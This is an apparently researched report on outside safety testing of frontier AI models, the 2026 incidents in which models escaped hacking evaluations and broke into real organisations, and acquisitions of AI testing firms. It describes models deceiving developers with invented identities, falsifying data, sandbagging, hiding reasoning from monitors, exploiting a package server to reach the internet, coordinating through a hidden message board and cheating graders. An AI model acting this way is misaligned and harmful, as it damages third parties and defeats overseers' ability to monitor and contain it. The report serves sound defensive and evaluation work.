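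Two releases in 2026 went ahead without the UK institute's full checks. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards late in testing to address a problem. It reported that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the final version, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) notes that the institute could not properly test that version to verify the fix. In September, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that the decision caused concern inside the British government, citing people who spoke to the Financial Times.

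The developer always makes the release decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. OpenAI also requires a model to pass an in-house alignment test before staff can use it. Neither company describes a result from an outside tester that would automatically block a launch. An outside tester's findings may well have changed a release date without any announcement, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that this has never happened.

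### What governments ask for

American and European rules both encourage outside testing, but neither gives the tester a veto over release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary scheme for developers, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

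Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes an order under which agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the two sides may choose together. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or government approval.

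The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) describes the timing differently, with the 30 days running up to the model's broader release. Under Taft's reading, the trusted partners receive the model after the government, and the public may wait longer still. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

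Thirty days would be ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. But a company that only rents the model may learn little from the results, because the benchmarks are classified and the scheme includes nondisclosure terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm adds that the government may build on the voluntary pre-release testing that CAISI already does, which concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The order therefore doesn't help the shop find out whether its model will follow instructions in a stranger's email.

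The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models but does not specify who must do it. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Its safety chapter commits developers who sign it to using qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They do not need independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge whether the risk is acceptable.

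Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and it engages outside evaluators under that framework. Outside testing is becoming part of legal compliance as well as a voluntary practice. The exceptions still leave room for argument, especially over what counts as similarly safe when a developer releases a new version every few months.

### Short access and late changes

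Apollo had three days with Astra, and fast access to the model let it run a simulated research task 10,000 times. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of those runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification (0.9983¹⁰⁰).

Computing power cannot replace the time people need to design tests and read the results. Apollo had a short window, and the model often suspected it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The UK institute measured how well Astra could control its written reasoning, but ran out of time to complete the tests with tools and longer tasks that would have shown whether the model can evade a monitor in practice. It therefore made no claim about how easily people can monitor the model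 overall.

Late changes cause a different problem, because even a careful test may describe a version that differs from the released one. GPT-5.5 is the clearest example. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra, which is probably close enough for assessing a broad tendency such as deception but less so for a jailbreak, since a small change to a filter can make one work or stop it working. Results also become out of date when a developer fixes a fault after the tester has finished. A buyer should check whether the tester repeated the test on the released version or the developer only reported that the fix worked.

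### Models that suspect a test

Models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. Apollo found such remarks in 41% of Astra's runs at its second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These figures come from different tests and can't be ranked.

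A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so the test understates the risk. Or it may treat the scene as a game and do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the risk. The UK institute ran into the second possibility with Astra. After models had attacked real open-source projects during cyber testing, in cases like those in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute simulated that situation. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every reply, so Astra could not harm anything real.

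When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra acted out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs, for example by writing malicious code for a project outside the exercise and inventing identities to deceive developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. Astra often noted that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had rightly concluded that nothing was real, the 60 cases would be much weaker evidence of danger. The institute is not ready to assume this, because in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted out of bounds. It was still running follow-up experiments when the card was published.

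Making tests look more like ordinary work can partly remedy models' suspicion that they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra taking over the final step. Remarks about a test appeared in 9.6% of those runs, far below Apollo's rates but above the 0.76% in the original work. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the tasks. The gap was similar, at about 57%, without the tasks in which either model had shown signs of suspicion. Outside testers rarely have real work to replay, but a company testing its own agent does. The shop could build its probes from genuine customer emails, after removing personal details, and the model would have less reason to treat them as a test.

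That remedy depends on the model writing its suspicion down. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could follow an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, 61% of the time when the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. Sol could do so 16% of the time. OpenAI also told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol and fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI has not reported Astra deliberately underperforming in this test without being told to, but it concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that tried. An outside tester with a few days of access, or with only a summary of the reasoning, is even less able to catch one.

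## The 2026 failures in testers' own environments

Testers usually measure how well a model can hack with a capture-the-flag exercise, which is a simulated break-in. The tester builds a small network, hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of the machines, and instructs the model to get in and retrieve it. The network should have no outside connection, so that the model can attack only the tester's own systems. In 2026, some of the exercises that Irregular ran on developers' unreleased models turned out to have live internet access, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used it to break into the systems of real organisations.

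### What the models reached

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and reports three incidents, spread over six runs, all in environments that Irregular had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that this was untrue. As is usual in capability evaluations, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in the released products.

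Four of the six runs affected the same company. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with the company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real site, obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's public package registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it, including one at a security company whose systems the model then entered. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

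Anthropic has since raised the count to four incidents and seven runs. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while collecting material for METR. One of them recorded a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review turned up no other case of similar severity.

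The other developers have published less. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data but was still investigating. Meta confirmed that its models had breached another organisation in a similar way and promised a full retrospective, according to The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems.

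Accounts date the break-ins to April or May, depending on whose models they describe. Google's happened in May. The earliest of the first three that Anthropic found happened in April, but it later found one from January. Models were therefore escaping from Irregular's exercises by January, about six months before anyone noticed.

### Who noticed, and when the public heard

| Date in 2026 | Event |
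|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records, stops all its hacking evaluations and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms its case |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its own account |
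| 9 September | Anthropic adds the January incident |
| 18 September | Bloomberg reports Google's three break-ins |

Neither the tester nor the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July detected any of this. The Python registry's security systems removed the malicious package, but nobody traced it to a test. Meta heard about its case from Irregular, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

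Constantin reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July, so the public learned about Google roughly seven weeks after Google did. On 7 August, a spokesperson declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Client confidentiality may explain that. It is harder to explain why Irregular's own account, a week later, said the company had waited for public comments from all the relevant customers, when Google's confirmation was still five weeks away.

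### The UK institute's open connection

An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in the same month had a different cause, because the institute had given its models internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. The institute wanted the models to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters.

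In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to argue for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being careful.

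The network worked as the institute intended, so a check of the connection would have found nothing wrong. The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The instructions listed which networks the models could attack but did not restrict what they could do on the internet. In some runs, an error in the task also led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That error can't fully explain the failures, because Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in runs where it had everything it needed.

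General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. OpenAI learned of its model's part in the incident on 3 August.

### OpenAI's escape

OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI had isolated the environment except for an internal server from which models could install software packages. That server could reach the internet, and the models exploited flaws in it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They used it to get online and as a message board for sharing discoveries with one another.

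OpenAI had several weeks to stop this. A model first reached the internet on 26 May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden access before the end of the month. When the package server failed on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not know about the message board, and OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations after rebuilding the server. By 8 July, models were online again. They then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI led staff to the cause.

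No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on the message board were among those 198. Together with the faulty tasks at the UK institute, this is fair evidence that an impossible exercise makes a model more likely to look for a solution outside it. The escape also undermined the measurement. Most of the models involved already had the right flag through cheating, and OpenAI's grader did not check how they had obtained it.

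### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces most of the problems to the company's controls on internet access. It focuses on an exercise in which a model helps a dishonest employee of an invented company steal data. Engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real business, but this time they missed a little-known domain. Irregular says the site lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could have broken in. Such cases were also hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and the company typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

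It is less clear who made the mistake. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between the two companies. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reports that Irregular accepted part of the responsibility and attributed the rest to how its customers had set up their software. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a plainer account at a Bloomberg event in November, saying that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls and that Irregular had corrected this the same day.

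Irregular also defends giving models some internet access in tests, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may look less dangerous than it will be when people misuse it after release. The UK institute had the same reason for its open connection. This is a good argument for some tests, but it doesn't excuse a connection that the client did not know about. A tester who grants access deliberately can watch it, limit it to named sites and tell the model what the limits are. Even a narrow connection carries some risk, since OpenAI's models got out through a server that existed only to supply software.

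Critics objected mainly that outsiders could not check Irregular's account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company gave no total number of incidents, only phrases such as "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" and pointed out that it also omitted dates, the names of those responsible for the repairs and any criteria for judging whether the repairs had worked.

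Woodward also objected to the claim that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents", because several break-ins with a shared cause are still several break-ins. Anthropic's account supports him, since it says each of its first three incidents involved a different evaluation scenario, whereas Irregular traced the issue to a single one. Irregular may mean that one faulty setting caused them all, which is plausible, but readers cannot tell how many exercises had that setting or how many organisations the models reached.

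Irregular promised a white paper on running such tests safely, but it does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, and it has not announced an outside audit. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks from about September and can be extended. METR does not seem to have published its findings yet. The episode has not obviously hurt Irregular's business. The company was raising money at a $1.5 billion valuation in September, according to Globes.

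### How much the models contributed

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had believed the real systems they attacked were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of this account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The company replayed the runs from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5's behaviour, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It attacked much less often when it saw hints that the attack was unauthorised. The research model that had stopped on its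 own may have done so by chance, since it continued in most of the replays.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and ran it 150 times on each model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the software running the simulation was set up to provoke bad behaviour. The models also concluded, correctly, that the simulation was not real. Still, the judgement that a tester might rely on to keep a model inside the exercise failed in about a third of these runs, even with the better models.

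### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices the company has asked every tester to commit to when using unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The test environment should connect only to the model by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution and monitor every run as it happens.

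The instructions should state what is in and out of scope. Anthropic wants them worded as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left the connection open. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false, and the model may treat whatever it finds online as part of the simulation.

Anthropic has added a classifier to its own environments to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic admits that its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside testers ran.

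After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI restricted internet access, built more isolated environments, tightened control over model weights and put more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. It also locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. For outside testers, it announced a review in August covering scope, isolation, requests for internet access, conditions for stopping a test and the reporting of incidents. The announcement listed questions but set no rules, so it is harder to judge than Anthropic's practices.

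### One supplier and four developers

Four developers had the same accident because they had bought tests from the same supplier, Irregular. Constantin argues that because the cause was one misconfigured environment, the lesson is about managing suppliers rather than about what models can do, as it would be if four companies had separately lost control of their models. This is mostly right about Irregular, but it does not cover the UK institute or OpenAI, which ran their own tests and also failed to watch them closely enough.

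If several developers' hacking scores come from one tester, a fault in its environment can also distort them all in the same way, and comparing the scores would not reveal it. Sharing a supplier did help in this case, because Irregular could warn its other clients within days once Anthropic had found the fault.

A tester can also cause harm, as it did to the companies whose systems the models entered, which had no part in the tests. The shop could easily have been one of them if it had a weak password and a name that an engineer thought was invented. It is unclear who would compensate the victims. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer Martin's questions about whether any of the organisations was considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

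### Checks that would have caught the error

The easiest check would have been to verify isolation. Before each evaluation, a program inside the environment tries to reach a few outside addresses, and the evaluation starts only if every attempt fails. This takes minutes and would very probably have exposed Irregular's open connection. It would not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the models there found an indirect way out. Finding gaps like that requires attacking the environment, so Anthropic asks testers to have the model itself try to escape beforehand, without internet access and under close human supervision.

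A tester can also avoid using a real business's name by choosing a domain ending that internet standards reserve and nobody can register, such as ".test" or ".example". These endings make an exercise look less real, so a tester who wants realistic names should check again before every run that no real business uses them, as Irregular now proposes.

Live review of transcripts and network traffic limits the damage if isolation fails. Each of Anthropic's seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to step in. Anthropic had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, and a sample is unlikely to catch events this rare. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶).

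Irregular counters that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, so a monitor struggles to pick out the forbidden ones. This is a real difficulty when a test has internet access, but in a sealed environment any connection to an outside address proves there is a fault, and a simple rule can stop the run.

A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated. Without the reasoning, the same monitor flagged about half. Testers should therefore have a monitor that is given only the actions and their results, alongside any that reads the reasoning.

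These checks need a named owner, one person who signs off the isolation test, receives the alerts and can stop a run. Anthropic and Irregular each had access to records that would have shown the open connection, and each could have reviewed them more thoroughly. At OpenAI, the team that saw the first signs and the leaders who handled the July outage each had different information. The owner should also keep a record of how each environment was set up. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a tester who finds a fault three months later could tell a client if that client's runs had used the faulty configuration.

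The last safeguard is a duty to notify. On 16 October, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that these include telling every party whose systems a model compromised, even if that party was not the final target. The practices also include sharing timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. The tester's other clients need to know too, because the same fault may have affected their runs.

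The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a duty to notify begins only when somebody knows about a break-in. The victim of the January break-in had to wait until at least August to be told. Testers should therefore search their old logs on a fixed schedule, and again whenever another tester reports a new kind of failure.

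## Who has bought the testing companies

Between August 2024 and early December 2026, at least nine specialist testing vendors agreed to a sale, and Anthropic hired the team of a tenth. Most of the buyers have been security companies, although people often take the best-known deal, OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo in March 2026, as a sign that AI developers are buying up the companies that test them. Irregular tests models for four AI developers, none of which owns it.

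### The deals by kind of buyer

The table gives the month each deal became public. The prices of the Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, F5 and Check Point deals come from the research firm Forrester's analysis *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which marks some of them as approximate. CrowdStrike did not disclose what it is paying for Dreadnode, but Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report of $95 million.

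| Kind of buyer | Announced | Buyer | Company and its work | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | August 2025 | Anthropic | Humanloop (staff only): checks on prompts and model output | None published |
| AI developer | March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo: automated attacks and quality tests | Not disclosed |
| Security company | August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence: model testing and filters | About $500 million |
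| Security company | April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI: model-file scanning and red teaming | $650 million |
| Security company | September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI: filters and red teaming | $180 million |
| Security company | September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera: filters and red teaming | About $300 million |
| Security company | November 2025 | Zscaler | SPLX: automated red teaming | None published |
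| Security company | November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode: automated red teaming | $95 million |
| Software company | December 2025 | Red Hat | Chatterbox Labs: model testing and filters | None published |
| Software company | August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI: red teaming, filters and compliance | None published |

Cisco is best known for network equipment but also sells security products, and Forrester counts it among the security vendors. Red Hat, owned by IBM, sells open-source software for running large computer systems. Anaconda distributes software for programming in Python and now wants to offer security and compliance too, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

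CrowdStrike has signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode but had not completed the purchase by early December. It expects to complete it by 31 January 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M*. The table probably misses some deals, because companies often buy small start-ups without announcing it.

### How much AI developers have bought

Security companies made six of the ten deals, while AI developers and software companies made two each. Humanloop's software helped companies check the quality of their prompts but did not attack anything. If that deal is left out, OpenAI is the only AI developer among the nine remaining buyers. Red Hat could also count as an AI developer, because its parent IBM trains the Granite models, which would bring AI developers to three of the ten deals.

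AI developers have probably also spent much less than security companies. The five published prices that security companies paid or agreed to pay add up to $1.725 billion. OpenAI's price for Promptfoo is unknown, but investors valued the company at $86 million in 2025. If OpenAI paid three times that, or $258 million, that would be about 13% of the combined total. Including the other deals, whose prices are unpublished, would lower that share.

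The claim that AI developers are absorbing the market is more plausible when measured by how widely the tools are used than by how many companies have been bought. Many companies that never bought anything from OpenAI run Promptfoo's free tool, which OpenAI now owns, on their own machines. Its page on the code-hosting site GitHub describes it as "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic", so one of OpenAI's main rivals has relied on it. A count of outright purchases also leaves out partial ownership, such as Meta's stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and evaluates models.

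### Deals that did not buy a tester

Some acquisitions reported as "AI security" deals do not involve testing AI systems. In October 2026 Anthropic bought Opaque Systems, whose technology lets an AI system work with sensitive data while the computer's hardware keeps that data protected (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*). This protects a customer's records from whoever operates the machine, but it does not test whether someone could trick an agent into revealing them.

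Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, has signed a letter of intent to buy Aisle, a company in Prague with about 50 staff. Aisle's tools use AI to find flaws in ordinary software, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*. Aisle reported that its system found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in one release of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Such a scan could check the code around the shop's refund agent, but not how the agent responds to a hostile email.

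Security companies have made such purchases too. Forrester lists eight deals by security vendors over 18 months, and four of them mainly bought tools for monitoring or controlling how a company uses AI:

- CrowdStrike bought Pangea for $260 million.
- Cato Networks bought Aim Security for $300–350 million.
- SentinelOne bought Prompt Security for about $250 million.
- Tenable bought Apex Security for about $105 million.

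Together these cost more than a third of the roughly $2.5 billion that Forrester's eight prices add up to.

Buyers of testing companies often wanted more than testing. Forrester says the Lakera and CalypsoAI deals were for filters that protect live systems, and lists checks on models as the purpose only of Cisco's deal. CrowdStrike is reportedly paying $400 million for Fiddler, which mainly monitors agents in use, and less than $100 million for Dreadnode. Fiddler also evaluates agents before release, so a looser definition of testing would bring the security companies' total to seven deals.

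These purchases are still a small part of the security industry's dealmaking. Kovacs reports in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* that SecurityWeek tracked 426 cybersecurity mergers and acquisitions in 2025, 13 of them involving AI companies, up from eight in 2024. The trend continued in 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, describes bringing AI tools in-house as the theme of May's deals and of much of the year.

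### Promptfoo before the sale

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024 to help developers test AI applications systematically. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they report that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool by the time of the sale to OpenAI and 130,000 were using it each month. The company had 23 staff. The founders wrote that security and safety tests had turned out to be the biggest obstacle to releasing AI products, especially at large companies.

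Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million, including $18.4 million in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The investors included Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz. The July round valued the company at $86 million, a figure Kovacs attributes to the data company PitchBook. OpenAI did not disclose the purchase price, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investors made a large profit or the company sold for less than it had hoped.

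OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. The purchase probably closed within a week, since Promptfoo wrote in a notice dated 16 March, in the introduction to its code repository, that it had joined OpenAI.

### The promises to users

The founders made three commitments to users:

- The tool would remain open source.
- It would continue to support many companies' models.
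- The team would keep serving existing customers.

OpenAI repeated the commitment to the open-source project in its own announcement, but it did not mention support for other companies' models.

None of these promises has an end date or a measure of whether OpenAI has kept it. "A diverse range" of providers could mean six or 60. Keeping the project open source also does not guarantee that new features will go into it. OpenAI announced plans to build the open-source project and to add testing features to Frontier, its platform on which businesses create and run AI agents. It could give the best new attacks to paying Frontier customers first without breaking its promises.

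OpenAI plans to build automated red teaming into Frontier, covering prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools and breaches of a company's own policies. It also wants tests to run while engineers are still building an agent, and reports to record the tests and later changes for auditors. It gave no date for these plans. If the shop built its refund agent on Frontier, one supplier could provide the model, the software that runs the agent and the tests for both.

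### The end of OpenAI's own testing product

OpenAI already had a product for checking model output, Evals, which ran on its website. In June 2026 it published a guide recommending Promptfoo to Evals customers. OpenAI planned to stop existing users from changing anything in Evals after 31 October and to shut the service down on 30 November.

Customers had to move their tests by hand. The OpenAI guide describes rebuilding each test in Promptfoo from its prompts, test cases and scoring rules, then running it again, without relying on an export from Evals. The same test may score differently in the two systems, so a company whose score fell after switching would not know whether its product had got worse. It could have found out by running both systems on the same version of its product before 31 October. A company that missed that date can instead test its old version in Promptfoo, if it kept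 one.

The change also benefits customers. Tests in Evals belonged to OpenAI's platform, while a Promptfoo test is a file that customers keep and can run on their own computers. The same file can test another company's model with few changes. Some functions, including the review of test data, stay on OpenAI's platform, and OpenAI suggests a separate feature called Datasets for people new to testing.

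The retirement of Evals also shows that OpenAI closes products that no longer fit its plans. Evals users had about six months between the migration guide and the planned shutdown. A company that relies on Promptfoo for its pre-release checks should expect no more notice than that if OpenAI stops supporting the tool, although the company could keep running its own copy of the code.

### What has changed in the code since

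Promptfoo is developed in public, so anyone can check some of the promises. Ecosyste.ms, which collects statistics on open-source projects, has figures for mid-June 2026, about three months after the takeover.

Promptfoo still uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software. OpenAI could put a different licence on future versions but could not take back versions already released. The licence covers only the code, not Promptfoo's remote attack-writing service. If OpenAI closed that service, a user's copy would still run but would find fewer vulnerabilities.

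Promptfoo has also continued to support models from OpenAI's rivals. Before the deal, its *Release Notes* list new models from many companies, including Anthropic, Google, xAI and Amazon. Afterwards, version 0.121.6 added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and version 0.121.9 added OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools. In its April introduction, Promptfoo still named Anthropic, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock among the services whose models users could compare. This is good evidence that OpenAI has not cut off its competitors, but weaker evidence that Promptfoo supports them equally well, since listing a model does not show how quickly the team fixes faults that affect only that model.

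Promptfoo was still releasing new versions in May, including 0.121.13. Its repository grew from 8,187 commits, or saved changes, in April to 8,907 by mid-June. The average for the whole year was about 350 a month, so work does not seem to have slowed. The package was downloaded more than 415,000 times in a month, but automated systems download software repeatedly, so this is a poor measure of the number of users.

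OpenAI, the new owner, offers a Promptfoo plugin for its coding agent, Codex. In the repository, 62 proposed changes have a "codex" label, although some may predate the sale.

It is too early to tell whether outsiders are contributing less. Ecosyste.ms counts 152 accounts, including automated ones, that committed changes in the year to June, but about nine months of that year fell before the sale. It counts only 54 accounts that proposed changes in the same year, so at least one of the two counts is incomplete. A better check, possible from March 2027, would compare how many people outside OpenAI had changes accepted in the year before 16 March 2026 and in the year after.

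Accounts that appear to be Webster's and D'Angelo's made 62% of all commits to the project. If OpenAI stopped maintaining the tool, the licence would allow others to continue developing a copy, but they would have to do so without Webster and D'Angelo.

### Why buyers buy

Companies that sell AI agents increasingly need test results to close a sale. Ashley, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, argues in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) that large customers insist on red teaming and compliance monitoring before they give an agent access to live systems. Ashley says sellers without them face longer negotiations and will either acquire a company that provides them or lose deals. This is one analyst's opinion, but it fits OpenAI's stated reasons for buying Promptfoo.

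OpenAI already had its own red team and, by July 2026, an automated attacker called GPT-Red, so it did not need Promptfoo to learn how to attack a model. Promptfoo offered a product that ordinary companies already used, with reports that their security and legal staff could read. OpenAI's decision to retire its own Evals product in favour of Promptfoo suggests that it thought Promptfoo was better.

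Security companies have a different reason to buy. They already sell firewalls and monitoring software to their customers, but those products were not built for AI systems. Forrester describes a race to acquire experts and get products on sale quickly, amid signs that large companies would pay for them. It also says each vendor wanted to avoid being the only major one with nothing to offer on AI security. That last motive may explain why F5, Check Point and CrowdStrike all announced purchases in September 2025.

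Testing also helps companies sell protection, because a company that finds faults in a system can offer filters to block them. CrowdStrike will use Dreadnode's findings to recommend rules for Falcon Guardian, its product for controlling agents while they run. Red Hat plans to combine Chatterbox Labs' tests and filters with its own platform for running AI models. It stresses that the tests work with any model, which matters because its customers choose their own.

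The acquisitions are convenient for customers, but Forrester warns that none of the acquired tools will be ready on the first day. It expects them to be quicker to integrate than most because the start-ups were small and had few products. CrowdStrike expects to sell the Dreadnode and Fiddler products by the end of January 2027. A company that now uses Dreadnode should ask whether it will still be able to buy the tool without the rest of CrowdStrike's platform.

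### Why founders sell

Webster and D'Angelo gave access and resources as their reasons for selling to OpenAI. They wrote that the team could work there within the models and the systems that run them, which outside testers usually cannot access. They called this the fastest way to get secure AI to more people. Their announcement did not mention money, but founders seldom give other motives in public announcements.

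Promptfoo's finances probably also contributed to its sale to OpenAI. Most of its users paid nothing, and garak and PyRIT are also free, so the company had to earn its income from large customers, who take a long time to sign up and expect support in several countries. A team of 23 would have struggled to provide that support without raising more money, and OpenAI already had the sales staff.

Forrester sees similar pressures across the market. Governments increasingly want suppliers to keep data and staff within their borders, which a small company cannot afford to do everywhere. Heads of security have tight budgets and may prefer to add a feature to an existing contract rather than sign a new one. A small company can solve both problems by selling early to a rich company.

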